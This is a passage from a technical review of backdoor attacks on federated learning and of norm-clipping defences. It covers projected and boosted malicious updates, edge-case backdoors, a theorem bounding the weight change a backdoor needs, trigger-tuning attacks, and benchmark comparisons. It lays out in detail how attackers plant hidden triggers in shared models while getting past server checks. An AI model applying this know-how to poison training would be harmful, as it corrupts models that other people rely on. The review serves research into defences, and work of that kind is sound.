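|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| Tweets | 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 150 |

If all clients had equal weight, the boost factor would be the number of clients. The CIFAR-10 attacker would then send an update of length 1, half of what the bound allows. The digit attacker would send one of length 9, which the server would clip to 2, and the tweet attacker would send one of length 0.1, a fifteenth of the bound. In these experiments the server weighted clients by how much data they held, so the actual factors varied. The boosted update would exactly reach the bound if the attacker held 5% of the round's data in the CIFAR-10 experiment, or 15% in the digit experiment.

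These radii look hand-tuned, not calculated from M/β. If an attack uses only part of its allowance, the results make clipping look stronger than it is. The attacker also had to adjust its other settings to suit the ball. On tweets, with a radius of 0.01, Wang and colleagues started the attacker's learning rate at 0.001, a fiftieth of the honest clients' rate. Larger steps would presumably have taken the model outside such a small ball every time.

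A radius of 2 on CIFAR-10 was small enough to get past clipping but not Krum, Multi-Krum or RFA, which compare the updates with one another. Against those defences, Wang and colleagues started with a smaller radius and reduced it by 0.2% per round, which halves it about every 350 rounds. Starting radii of 0.5 and 1.5 worked best. The honest clients' learning rate fell at the same rate, so their updates probably got shorter too. If the radius had stayed fixed, the malicious updates would have stood out more and more.

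On CIFAR-10, projecting once every 10 gradient steps worked better than projecting after every step. Sun and colleagues projected even less often, running their whole unconstrained training procedure, typically a few passes over the data, before each projection. Projecting only once, at the end, would be the same as train-and-scale.

It's not obvious why waiting to project helps. In the two-parameter example it would hurt, because the model drifts towards (3, 1) between projections, and projecting from there gives a worse point on the surface. One possible reason is momentum. The optimiser that Wang and colleagues used carries over 90% of its accumulated step from one iteration to the next, and a projection changes the model's position without changing that accumulated step. Another possible reason is that ten steps without projection let the model cross a poor region that it couldn't cross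 if it had to return to the ball after each step. Wang and colleagues report the result without testing an explanation.

### What the attacker has to know

The unboosted variant requires control of the client's training procedure and a good estimate of M. If the attacker guesses too high, the server clips the update and the attack loses some of the benefit of projection. If the attacker guesses too low, the update is shorter than the bound allows.

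To boost accurately, the attacker must also know the client's weight in the average. Wang and colleagues note that under data-based weighting, this requires the total number of training examples held by all selected clients. An ordinary client has no obvious way to learn this total. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 14 attacks and 17 defences, weights all clients equally. This prevents clients from gaining weight by exaggerating their dataset sizes, but it makes β easier to work out, since β then depends only on the number of clients per round and the server learning rate.

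Dao and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows nothing about the other clients or the server's aggregation rule, while Sun and colleagues allow it to know much more. With ten clients, a server learning rate of 1 gives β = 10 and a rate of 0.1 gives β = 100, so with a bound of 2 the landing point is at most 0.2 from w in the first case and 0.02 in the second. An attacker who doesn't know the rate can still send an update of the right length, but may optimise a point ten times too far from w.

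The attacker also has to measure distance the way the server does. The running averages in an image network's normalisation layers are part of the stored model, even though gradient descent does not train them. In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) say it is unclear how a norm bound should realistically apply to these averages, and they use a different kind of normalisation. Wang and colleagues removed the layers from their CIFAR-10 network because they can harm accuracy in federated learning. The published tests of projection on image networks therefore do not address how the norm bound should treat running averages, which a real server would have to decide.

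### How honest updates move the landing point

The boosted variant lands on x only if the honest updates cancel. With equal weights, the new global model is actually

w_new = x + (η/m) · (sum of the honest updates)

In the setting of Sun and colleagues, this extra term can easily exceed the radius of the attacker's ball. Suppose the 29 honest updates each have norm 1 and are at right angles to one another, which is close to what Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed. Their sum has norm √29, or about 5.4, and dividing by 30 gives a shift of 0.18. With a bound of 3, the attacker's radius is only 0.1. Honest norms of 2 would give a shift of 0.36.

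The global model therefore usually ends up well outside the ball that the attacker searched. This weakens the backdoor only if the shift changes the model's behaviour on the backdoor inputs, and in a model with many parameters, most of the shift may have little effect on that behaviour. But updates from honest clients who hold similar inputs with correct labels will work directly against the backdoor, as in the test by Sun and colleagues, where the attacker wanted sevens written by certain people to be read as ones.

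### The search for a better bounded attack

Sun and colleagues wrote that boosted projected gradient descent may not be the strongest attack in a single round, and that an adversary could try to construct the worst-case update within the norm bound directly, without boosting. They also thought better strategies might exist for an attacker who can take part in several rounds.

Anticipate, an attack by Wen and colleagues, also plans over several rounds. The attacker simulates one round in which the server averages the attacker's update with those of a few imitation clients, then several more rounds without the attacker. The imitation clients train on random batches of the attacker's own clean data, because the attacker can't see anyone else's. The attacker adds up the global model's backdoor and clean losses after every simulated round, computes the gradient of the total with respect to the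 submitted model, and adjusts that model to reduce the total.

The simulation addresses the landing-point problem directly because it includes an estimate of the honest updates. Wen and colleagues tested it under norm bounding, with one malicious client taking part in randomly chosen rounds out of the first 500. The client took part in 100 rounds for images and tweets, and 50 for next-word prediction. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, looking nine rounds ahead gave an average backdoor accuracy of 73.75% after the last attack, compared with 47.55% for a baseline that trained greedily and scaled the result to the bound. The figures were 31.26% and 10.97% on next-word prediction, but the gap was much smaller on tweets, at 29.93% and 26.88%.

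Much of the gain on CIFAR-10 seems to come from planning for the rounds in which the attacker is absent. When the attacker took part in every round of the attack period, the gap shrank to 4.34 percentage points (68.04% against 63.70%). Looking farther ahead planted the backdoor faster but did not always make it last longer, and looking nine rounds ahead gave the highest accuracy at the end of training. The baseline rescales its update once, so the results don't show how much better Anticipate is than projected training. A client whose data differ greatly from the other clients' would be a poor model of them.

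Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly taken other approaches. In Fenaux and colleagues' experiments, the attacker sees the honest updates and could calculate the shift in the landing point exactly, but against clipping it only rescales a finished update. For a different defence, AlignIns, they formulate an attack with a hard limit on the norm at the median honest norm, but they leave testing it to future work.

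Subramanian and colleagues target Krum rather than clipping. They use a step they call a projection, which is centred on an honest-looking reference update and applied only once, after training. If the malicious update is too far from the reference, the attacker moves it at most 75% of the way there. Stopping short preserves some of the backdoor but can leave the result outside the intended ball, which a true projection would not allow.

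Other attacks adjust the backdoor trigger. In *DOPA* (2025), a single malicious client simulates how other clients might train and optimises the trigger to work across those simulations. Dai and colleagues describe two earlier attacks, CerP and PFedBA, that tune the trigger while training the malicious model. PFedBA looks for a trigger whose gradients align with those of the ordinary task. None of these attacks computes the worst-case update that Sun and colleagues had in mind, and that problem still appears to be open. Tuning the trigger may make solving it less important to an attacker. If the model already comes close to misclassifying inputs that carry the trigger, a smaller parameter change is needed, so even a small ball is more likely to contain a backdoored model.

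## Why some backdoors need only a small update

A small ball around w is useful to the attacker only if it contains a model with the backdoor. The radius needed varies a lot between backdoors, even with the same network and training data.

### Rare triggers and common target words

Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the difference in 2018, using the word-prediction backdoor that completes "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". They replaced either the last word of the trigger sentence or the target word, trained a new backdoored model, multiplied the update by 80, and recorded its norm. The last column gives that norm divided by 80, which is the distance between the backdoored model and w.

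| Last trigger word (uses in the Reddit data) | Target word (uses) | Norm after boost | Distance from w |
|---|---|---|---|
| is (8.6 million) | palatable (1,000) | 89.5 | 1.12 |
| is (8.6 million) | delicious (11,000) | 53.3 | 0.67 |
| is (8.6 million) | amazing (1.1 million) | 37.3 | 0.47 |
| looks (250,000) | delicious (11,000) | 45.7 | 0.57 |
| tastes (11,000) | delicious (11,000) | 26.7 | 0.33 |

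A backdoor needs a smaller update when its trigger words are rare and its target word is common. A clean model presumably gives "amazing" a higher probability than "palatable" after most sentences, so the attacker has to raise it less. Changing what the model predicts after "is" could also spoil many other predictions, unless the model learns to distinguish the trigger sentence from other sentences containing "is". Few sentences contain "tastes", so changing what follows it puts fewer predictions at risk.

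The norm changes much less than word frequency does. "Amazing" is 100 times as common as "delicious" but lowers the norm by only 30%, and "tastes" is nearly 800 times rarer than "is" but only halves it. These are also just five measurements on one sentence. People often write "tastes delicious", so a clean model may already give the attacker's word a higher probability after "tastes", regardless of how rare "tastes" is.

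The attacker also keeps the update small by training toward a narrow objective. An honest client's loss covers every word in a 64-word sequence, while the attacker's covers only the last word of the trigger sentence. Changing the model's other predictions does not lower the attacker's loss.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a single update to plant backdoors for ten trigger sentences. The global model reached at least 90% backdoor accuracy on all ten and lost less than 1% of main-task accuracy, but the norm of the update grew with the number of backdoors.

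### Edge-case backdoors

Wang and colleagues built a class of attacks called edge-case backdoors, which make a model misclassify natural inputs that it would normally get right but that are unlikely to appear in the training or test data. Formally, a p-edge-case set is a set of labelled examples in which every input has probability at most p under the distribution of ordinary inputs, for some small p above 0. The attacker can choose any labels. The definition excludes inputs with probability 0 because a server could recognise those more easily.

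The CIFAR-10 backdoor used 245 downloaded photos of Southwest Airlines planes, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels and labelled "truck". CIFAR-10 has a class for planes but contains no Southwest planes. Adding rotated copies gave 784 training images and 196 test images. The backdoor for handwritten digits used sevens labelled "1" from ARDIS, a collection of digits from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records. The attacker mixed 66 of these with 100 ordinary digits.

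An attacker can check whether candidate images are rare enough. Wang and colleagues ran ordinary digits through a trained classifier, recorded the outputs of its second-to-last layer, and fitted a Gaussian mixture to these outputs, with one Gaussian per class. The ARDIS digits had a much lower probability density under this mixture than ordinary test digits.

The proportion of edge cases in the attacker's data also matters. Too few produced a weak backdoor, but training only on edge cases moved the model far from w, which makes the update easier to clip or filter out.

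Wang and colleagues then gave honest clients some of the attacker's edge-case examples with correct labels. They tested attackers who held all, half or a tenth of these examples. For the word-prediction task, they distributed 40,000 copies of a sentence with the attacker's opening and a harmless ending among 80,000 clients. On all five tasks, the backdoor got weaker as honest clients held more of the examples, but it was still fairly strong when the attacker held only half, so the attacker's inputs don't have to be completely unknown to everyone else.

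This test measured backdoor accuracy, not update norms, so it doesn't show that rare inputs need a smaller update. The argument for that claim comes from a theorem.

### From adversarial examples to backdoors

An adversarial example is an input with a small, carefully chosen change that makes a classifier mislabel it. Wang and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, under certain conditions, if a small change to an input produces the attacker's label, then a small change to the model can create a backdoor that produces the same label on the original input.

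The theorem is about a fully connected network with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. The attacker changes a single layer, l. The symbols are:

- D is the set of ordinary examples, on which the network's output must stay the same.
- D_edge is the set of backdoor examples, and |D_edge| is how many there are.
- ε is a length such that every input in D_edge has an adversarial change shorter than ε that produces the attacker's label.
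- W is the weight matrix of layer l, and W′ is the matrix that replaces it.
- X is a matrix with one row for each example in D and D_edge. The row lists the numbers that enter layer l when the network processes that example.
- ρ is the smallest singular value of X. It is close to zero when some row is almost a combination of the others.

The theorem assumes that the rows of X are linearly independent, meaning that no row is exactly a combination of the others. It also assumes that no layer's weight matrix can make a vector longer. Then there is a W′ that plants the backdoor and satisfies

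‖W′ − W‖ ≤ ε · √|D_edge| / ρ

The proof constructs W′ directly:

1. Let A = W′ − W. For each ordinary example, with row x in X, require Ax = 0. Layer l then gives the same output as before, and so does the rest of the network.
2. For each backdoor example, let e be the change that its adversarial perturbation would cause in x. Require Ax = We. Then W′x = W(x + e), which is exactly what layer l would have produced for the adversarial example, so the later layers produce the attacker's label.
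3. Collect these conditions into one equation, AXᵀ = WE. The matrix E has a column e for each backdoor example and a column of zeros for each ordinary one. Because the rows of X are independent, the equation has a solution, and the solution with the smallest norm is A = WE(XXᵀ)⁻¹X.
4. Bound the factors. W contributes at most 1. The earlier layers can't lengthen a perturbation, so each e is shorter than ε and E contributes at most ε√|D_edge|. The remaining factor, (XXᵀ)⁻¹X, has norm 1/ρ. Multiplying these gives the theorem.

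For example, with ε = 0.1, 100 backdoor examples and ρ = 5, the bound is 0.1 × 10 / 5 = 0.2.

The formula fits the finding that several backdoors need a larger update than one. More backdoor examples increase √|D_edge|, and adding rows to X can lower ρ but never raise it. Protecting more ordinary examples also adds rows to X, so it can increase the bound too.

The proof also gives a lower bound. Subtracting the condition for an ordinary example xⱼ from the condition for a backdoor example xᵢ gives A(xᵢ − xⱼ) = Weᵢ, so

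‖A‖ ≥ ‖Weᵢ‖ / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

If Weᵢ has length 0.05 and the nearest ordinary example is 0.25 away, A has a norm of at least 0.2. If the nearest one is only 0.01 away, the norm is at least 5. The layer needs a much larger change to separate two nearly identical inputs, which is the theoretical argument for using edge cases. The lower bound holds only for changes that meet the exact conditions in steps 1 and 2, and an attacker might succeed with a smaller change that doesn't meet them.

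### How far the theorem applies

The theorem uses the operator norm of A, which is the largest factor by which A can multiply a vector's length. A server that clips updates uses the L2 norm of all the parameters, which can be much larger. A 512 × 512 matrix with 0.2 along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has an operator norm of 0.2 but an L2 norm of about 4.5.

The proof also works for the L2 norm. Step 4 bounds the L2 norm of E, and multiplying E by the other matrices can scale that norm by at most the product of their operator norms. The L2 norm of A is therefore also at most 0.2 in the example. No other layer changes, so the change to the whole model has the same L2 norm. When M = 2, one malicious client among ten can move the global model by 0.2 in one round.

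Concentrating the change in one layer might not work if the server limited the size of each layer's update separately. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning via Adaptive Layer-wise Gradient Alignment*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared honest and malicious updates to an image classifier and found that the ratio between their sizes varied from layer to layer. An update can therefore have an ordinary total norm and still be unusually large in one layer.

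The independence assumption is a bigger problem. The rows of X can be independent only if the layer has at least as many inputs as there are examples. The fully connected layers in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network take 512 inputs, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. At those layers, the attacker could protect at most a few hundred ordinary examples, with no guarantee that the network would still classify the others correctly. Even with fewer than 512 examples, ρ may be so small that the bound is of little use.

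Real layers can also lengthen vectors. *Poisoning with Cerberus* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem by multiplying the bound by the norms of all layers up to the one that changes. If there are five such layers and each can double a vector's length, the 0.2 in the example becomes 6.4.

The theorem shows only that a suitable W′ exists. It doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find it, or that the backdoor will work on a Southwest photo outside the attacker's set. It also gives only an upper limit on the change needed, so a server can't use it to choose an M that rules out backdoors.

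### Wider networks

The independence assumption is easier to satisfy in a wide layer, which suggests that large networks should be easier to backdoor. In experiments, Wang and colleagues found that the backdoor was easier to insert when they widened the convolutional layers of their CIFAR-10 network and harder when they narrowed them. For tweets, they varied the size of the word vectors and hidden layers from 25 to 200. The backdoor was easy to insert at 100 and above, and harder below that.

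Shrinking the network isn't a very attractive defence, because main-task accuracy fell too. The experiment compared accuracies, not update norms, so it doesn't show whether the wide networks needed smaller updates.

### Tuning the trigger

An attacker who adds an artificial pattern, or trigger, to inputs can choose the pattern to suit the model. In the theorem, ε is then the distance between an input with the trigger and a nearby input to which the model already gives the attacker's label. A trigger that suits the model better makes ε smaller, so the model needs to change less.

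Lyu and colleagues use this reasoning in their attack, CerP. Each malicious client tunes the trigger to make the current model more likely to give the target label, while keeping the trigger within a set distance of its original form. The client then trains the model on the tuned trigger, with a penalty for moving away from a clean model. The researchers tested the attack on loan data with at most three malicious clients per round. Tuning the trigger raised backdoor accuracy from 0% to at least 99.98% under each of five defences that discard or limit unusual updates, including Krum and Multi-Krum. Removing the penalty did not change the results with the tuned trigger, so on this dataset the tuning seems to explain the attack's success.

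In *FTA*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) train a second neural network to produce a different, faint pattern for each image. They argue that a fixed patch introduces features the classifier has never seen, so the classifier has to learn to link those features to the target label. Their patterns instead give an image internal features like those of the target class, which the classifier already links to that label. They retrain the pattern generator as the global model changes.

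The attack doesn't work if the pattern is too faint. When Qiao and colleagues kept reducing the pattern's permitted size, backdoor accuracy fell to nearly 0% on three of their four datasets. The attacker is in effect changing the image so that the model needs to change less. They say that FTA needs a much smaller update norm than other attacks, but their main evidence is that it stayed accurate under clipping and that its updates resembled those from honest clients.

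*SPA* (2025) similarly states that a model tends to learn a fixed trigger as a separate task, while an optimised trigger uses a weakness that the global model already has.

*DOPA* optimises one trigger across several simulated clients. The experiment used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The attack lasted 50 rounds, so a single malicious client would take part about five times on average. The table shows average backdoor accuracy over the ten rounds after the attack. A3FL also optimises its trigger, while Neurotoxin uses a fixed one and is designed to make the backdoor last by changing parameters that honest clients rarely change.

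| Attack | Malicious clients | No clipping | M = 1.0 | M = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 10 | 63.50% | 3.35% | 0.53% |
| A3FL | 1 | 99.20% | 99.24% | 23.69% |
| DOPA | 1 | 100% | 100% | 90.64% |

If clients have equal weight, five updates of length 0.1 can move the global model by at most 0.05 in total. A change this small seems unlikely to teach the model an arbitrary pattern, so the attack's success was probably due mostly to the trigger. But the attacks also differ in other ways, and these accuracies include any images that the trigger would have made an unattacked model misclassify.

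Tuning a trigger may be easier still when most of the model never changes. *ShadowFPT* (2026) attacks federated prompt tuning, in which clients share a frozen image-and-text model, CLIP, and train only a small set of prompt parameters. The attacker optimises the trigger against CLIP before federated training starts, then adapts it to the current prompt. The malicious update contains only prompt parameters, so a norm bound does not restrict the trigger optimisation.

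In the extreme case ε is 0, and the trigger fools the model without any malicious update. Lyu and colleagues think this is hard to achieve in practice, but no clipping bound could prevent it. Such a trigger would be an adversarial pattern. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that an attacker who can alter inputs when the model is in use could fool it with such a pattern without poisoning its training. Edge-case backdoors, however, work on photos and sentences that the attacker never alters.

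Backdoors that need only a small change may also be easier to remove. Fenaux and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored CIFAR-10 model on 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training data, while limiting the size of each gradient. This removed a backdoor that one malicious client among 20 had planted with an untuned trigger. The server needs some clean data but doesn't have to inspect individual updates. A backdoor with a tuned trigger might survive better, because fine-tuning on clean images won't necessarily repair a weakness the model had before the attack.

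## How well fixed clipping bounds hold up in experiments

Experiments on fixed clipping bounds seem to contradict each other, but later work suggests that much of the disagreement comes from testing different kinds of backdoor. In 2019, Sun and colleagues found that a well-chosen bound stopped a backdoor with almost no loss of main-task accuracy. In 2020, Wang and colleagues got a different kind of backdoor past clipping, in a paper subtitled "Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning".

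### A bound that worked on handwritten digits

Sun and colleagues used handwritten digits from EMNIST, which has about 100 images per writer. In each round, 30 clients each trained a small convolutional network for five passes over their own digits. The attacker picked 30 writers and tried to make the model classify their sevens, about 300 images, as ones. The attacker didn't care how the model classified other writers' sevens.

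One malicious client took part in every round. It used projected training and scaled its update up to the clipping bound. The attack worked with bounds of 10 and 5 but failed with a bound of 3, which hardly changed main-task accuracy. Most honest updates had norms below 2, so a bound of 3 left nearly all of them unchanged.

Even at the loosest bound, backdoor accuracy fell as the number of targeted writers rose from 10 to 50, because the attack had to make the model misclassify more varied handwriting and more honest clients held correctly labeled examples of it. The attack also did worse when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious.

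### A bound that failed on rare photos

Wang and colleagues tested their edge-case backdoors on a CIFAR-10 network with 200 clients, ten of which took part in each round, and a clipping bound of 2. The malicious client took part only once every ten rounds. Projected training still planted the Southwest Airlines backdoor, with or without boosting, once the researchers had tuned the projection radius. The same method also worked on tweets.

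Clipping also failed to stop a much cruder attack, in which the malicious client mixed mislabelled photos into its data and trained normally, without trying to stay within the bound. On CIFAR-10, Krum and Multi-Krum rejected its updates because they were too long, whereas clipping only shortened them. Wang and colleagues suspect that a series of shortened updates can gradually build up the backdoor.

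### Why the results differ

A looser bound is unlikely to explain why the attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded when the attack on digits failed. If clients have equal weight, the attacker on digits could move the global model by 3/30 = 0.1 in every round, or by 10 over 100 rounds. The attacker on CIFAR-10 could move it by 2/10 = 0.2 in one round out of ten, or by 2 over 100 rounds, which is a fifth of the distance in a tenth as many attacks. Distances in two different networks aren't really comparable, though, and a bound of 2 might be loose for one network and tight for another.

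The experiments differed greatly in how much honest clients' data could counteract the backdoor. In the digit experiment, honest clients could hold correctly labelled sevens from the targeted writers. If those 30 writers were all ordinary clients, at least one would take part in about a quarter of the rounds, and training on their sevens would counteract the backdoor. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, only the attacker had photos of Southwest planes. The backdoor was weaker when honest clients were also given correctly labelled ones.

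Lycklama and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, keeping the data and network the same and changing only the target. They compared prototypical targets, which are common in honest clients' data (such as ordinary sevens or green cars), with tail targets, which are rare (such as European-style sevens or Southwest planes). One client was malicious in each round, out of 30 in the digit task and 40 in the CIFAR-10 task.

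Without a bound, this client kept backdoor accuracy on the prototypical targets above 95% for digits and above 80% for CIFAR-10. Bounds of 1.0 for digits and 5.0 for CIFAR-10 stopped these backdoors with hardly any loss of main-task accuracy, even when the attacker used Anticipate, which simulates future rounds. Norm bounds had a limited effect on backdoors with tail targets.

Lycklama and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. Large collections of photos or text contain many small groups of unusual examples, and a model has to memorise some of them to do well. If the only client with photos of a certain kind is malicious, the model learns those photos with the wrong label. The server can't prevent memorisation without making the model worse for honest clients with unusual data.

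Clipping was much more reliable against an attacker who could act in only one round. Lycklama and colleagues had a malicious client scale up its update by a factor of 30 for digits and 100 for CIFAR-10. Without a bound, this planted the prototypical backdoors. Bounds of 4.0 and 5.0 stopped the attack, and none of the three adaptive attacks they tried got around them.

### An attacker who always uses the full bound

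Fenaux and colleagues gave the attacker more opportunities by having all 20 clients take part in every round. Each client held an equal random share of CIFAR-10. One malicious client scaled its update to exactly the bound and reached about 90% backdoor accuracy with a small pixel pattern as the trigger, and 99.08% with a pattern blended into the image.

In a further experiment with eight malicious clients out of 20, the attack succeeded at every clipping bound tested. Smaller bounds delayed the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy by up to 20%.

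Tightening the clipping bound M only delayed the backdoor. This is because once M is smaller than the norm of every client's update, the server shortens all updates to length M. Halving M again then halves honest and malicious updates alike, which has the same effect as halving the server learning rate. Training slows down, but the attacker's share of the average stays the same.

That share was large with eight malicious clients. If they all send the same update, their updates add up to a vector of length 8M, while twelve honest updates at right angles to each other add up to about 3.5M. The honest updates were probably better aligned, because the clients' data came from the same mixture, but even twelve identical ones would reach only 12M. With one malicious client, the malicious update contributes M and the 19 honest ones contribute between 4.4M and 19M. A tight bound might work better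 in that case, but the test of different bounds didn't include it.

Lowering M therefore reduces the attacker's relative influence only until the server starts clipping ordinary honest updates. Below that point, everyone's influence shrinks together.

### What a tight bound costs honest clients

A moderate bound has little effect on accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with 1,000 clients whose data differed, and accuracy was 86.6% with or without clipping. It fell to 84.2% when they took the median of each parameter and to 46.9% when they used Krum. Dao and colleagues ran a similar comparison on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits from 3,550 writers. Clipping reduced accuracy from 74.8% to 73.3%, while Krum reduced it to 68.2% and the median to 54.1%.

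Clipping slows training once the bound is smaller than the norm of honest updates. Suppose honest updates have a norm of 2 and the server sets M = 0.1. Each update shrinks to a twentieth of its length, so the model needs about 20 rounds to move as far as it would otherwise move in one. The server could compensate with a learning rate 20 times higher, but that would also let the attacker move the model up to 20 times as far in each round.

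A tight bound also reduces the influence of clients that send large updates. If one client's update has norm 4 and another's has norm 1, the first normally moves the model four times as far. With a clipping bound of M = 1, they move it equally far. This is useful if the larger update is malicious, but an honest client with unusual data may also need a large update to teach the model something new.

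Filters can be harsher than clipping on honest clients with unusual data. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled photos of Southwest planes, and Krum never accepted an update from any of them. In another test, an honest client held extra photos of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum rejected both the attacker and this client, and the resulting model was poor at recognising WOW planes. Clipping would have kept at least a shortened version of the honest update.

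### Clipping combined with fine-tuning

Fenaux and colleagues propose Hammer and Anvil, which combines two defences with opposite weaknesses. During training, clipping or a filter such as Krum limits updates that are far from the honest ones. After training, the server fine-tunes the model on a small set of clean data, which they expect to remove backdoors that depend on small changes. An attacker therefore needs an update small enough to get past the first defence but large enough to survive fine-tuning.

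The paper argues that with the right parameters no update can evade both defences, so the combination must work against any attack. But its argument shows only that each defence works against updates of some sizes, not that the two ranges meet. The paper leaves the size of the gap as a question for experiments.

During fine-tuning, the server limits the size of each gradient and raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles. The table shows the results with 2,000 clean images and the small pixel pattern as the trigger. In the Krum experiments, the attacker pulls its update towards the average of the honest ones until Krum selects it.

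| Malicious clients (of 20) | First defence | Backdoor accuracy after training | Backdoor accuracy after fine-tuning | Main-task accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clipping | 90.49% | 17.33% | 84.23% |
| 2 | Clipping | 99.93% | 40.33% | 83.95% |
| 4 | Clipping | 99.97% | 67.86% | 83.50% |
| 8 | Clipping | 99.97% | 83.99% | 84.02% |
| 1 | Krum | 96.94% | 11.74% | 76.15% |
| 2 | Krum | 99.48% | 10.91% | 75.11% |
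| 4 | Krum | 99.97% | 19.11% | 74.87% |
| 8 | Krum | 99.99% | 36.28% | 75.98% |

Neither defence used during training stopped the backdoor, but both made it easier to remove afterwards. With one malicious client, the same fine-tuning left backdoor accuracy at 87.47% after plain averaging and 17.33% after clipping. The fine-tuning settings matter here, since these runs used a gradient limit of 2, while the runs in which fine-tuning alone removed one client's backdoor used limits of 5 and 10.

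Fenaux and colleagues recommend the version with Krum, which they call Krum+. It brought backdoor accuracy below 50% for both triggers and every number of malicious clients tested. It also did this when clients' data differed and on MNIST, an easier dataset of handwritten digits. They count anything below 50% as a successful defence, which is generous because the trigger still worked on more than a third of images with eight malicious clients.

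Krum+ also leaves the model about eight percentage points less accurate than clipping with fine-tuning does. The paper describes the accuracy loss from Krum+ as small, but that is relative to Krum alone, which already loses much of those eight points. A federation that expects at most one or two bad members might reasonably prefer clipping.

Using only 500 clean images removed six of the eight backdoors planted under clipping, instead of four, but main-task accuracy fell to between 68% and 76%. Fenaux and colleagues think the model may overfit the small set and overwrite what it had learned earlier, including the backdoor.

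The attacks on Krum+ make the malicious update as large as Krum allows, but they don't train the backdoor to survive fine-tuning. Fenaux and colleagues tested an attack that does, called Forget-Me-Not, against fine-tuning alone. With eight malicious clients, backdoor accuracy fell from 95.5% to 35.70%. An attack that combined both aims would be a harder test of Krum+. Dao and colleagues rule out giving the server clean data in their tests, because it conflicts with the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide.

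### The same bound against five attacks

Papers differ in their number of clients, attack schedule and data, which makes their results hard to compare. BackFed, the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, runs the attacks and defences in one system. The attacker controls 10% of clients, and the server selects clients at random. Each malicious client poisons 20 of the 64 examples in every training batch. The attack starts once the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds. The table shows average backdoor accuracy over the last 30 rounds.

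| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, clipping | FEMNIST, no defence | FEMNIST, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pixel pattern | 58.2% | 48.9% | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Pattern split among clients | 37.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Edge-case | 46.6% | 46.8% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| A3FL (optimised pattern) | 96.9% | 90.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| IBA (pattern from a trained generator) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 98.0% |

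The split pattern on CIFAR-10 was the only backdoor that clipping clearly weakened. Clipping made no real difference to edge-case backdoors on either dataset, which fits the results of Wang and colleagues. It also didn't stop the fixed pattern on FEMNIST, where 10% of clients were malicious and each round used 30 clients, so a round included three malicious clients on average.

Clipping worked much better when the malicious clients had only one round to attack and scaled up their updates to replace the model. It reduced backdoor accuracy from 99.4% to 0.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.6% to 0.5% on handwriting data. This agrees with the single-round test by Lycklama and colleagues.

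Some attacks did worse in BackFed than in the papers that introduced them. The split pattern originally seemed stronger than an ordinary one, but in those experiments all the attackers were selected in the same round. With random selection, the pieces arrive in different rounds and don't reinforce each other. Dao and colleagues got higher backdoor accuracy when they restored the original schedule. Fenaux and colleagues also failed to plant this backdoor, even with no defence.

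A3FL's official code had a bug that let the values of poisoned images range from −2 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. Fixing it made the attack significantly weaker. Neurotoxin's original experiments used the same poisoned data for training and testing, which can make a backdoor look more general than it is. When Neurotoxin's malicious clients had different data instead of one shared dataset, they chose different parameters to change, and honest training erased the backdoor more easily.

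IBA's near-perfect scores need a different correction. Its trigger made the CIFAR-10 model misclassify up to 60% of test images before the attacker sent any poisoned updates, and clipping can't affect that part of the attack's success.

### One malicious client with an optimised trigger

*DOPA* reached 90.64% backdoor accuracy under a bound of 0.1, but the same caution applies because its trigger may already have caused misclassifications before the attack.

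That bound was much more effective against A3FL with one malicious client, but A3FL still reached 79.36% with five malicious clients. If these experiments used A3FL's official code, the error that Dao and colleagues found may also have affected the figures.

Differences between clients' data affected A3FL more than a clipping bound of 1.0 did. When most clients held images from only a few classes, A3FL reached 17.02% with no defence and 13.26% with the bound. *DOPA* stayed at essentially 100% in both cases. Its simulated clients differ in both data and learning rate, which prepares the trigger for differences between real clients.

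### Realistic numbers of malicious clients

Nearly all these experiments assume a far larger share of malicious clients than a large phone network is likely to have. The setups in *DOPA* and the main clipping tests by Wang and colleagues correspond to 1% of clients being malicious. Lycklama and colleagues used about 3%, BackFed uses 10%, and Fenaux and colleagues used 5% to 40%. Even 1% is a hundred times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for an attacker who manipulates updates.

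"Back to the Drawing Board" argues that federated learning is highly robust in practice with simple defences such as clipping, but its experiments cover only untargeted attacks, not backdoors. With no defence and 0.01% of clients malicious, direct manipulation of updates reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.4% to 73.4% on FEMNIST. With a robust aggregation rule in place, attackers controlling 1% of clients usually reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Clipping was as effective as more elaborate rules.

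These accuracy figures are weak evidence about backdoors, because a bound that protects overall accuracy may still let one in. An untargeted attacker has to spoil the model's answers on most inputs, and training on honest clients' data constantly corrects those answers. An edge-case attacker only has to change answers on inputs that hardly any honest client's data covers.

The estimate of how many clients an attacker can control also applies to backdoors, and the digit backdoor weakened well before the share of malicious clients fell to the estimated level. The experiments by Fenaux and colleagues are closer to a small federation, such as a group of 20 hospitals, where a single malicious member makes up 5% of the clients.

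### Enforcing a bound on hidden updates

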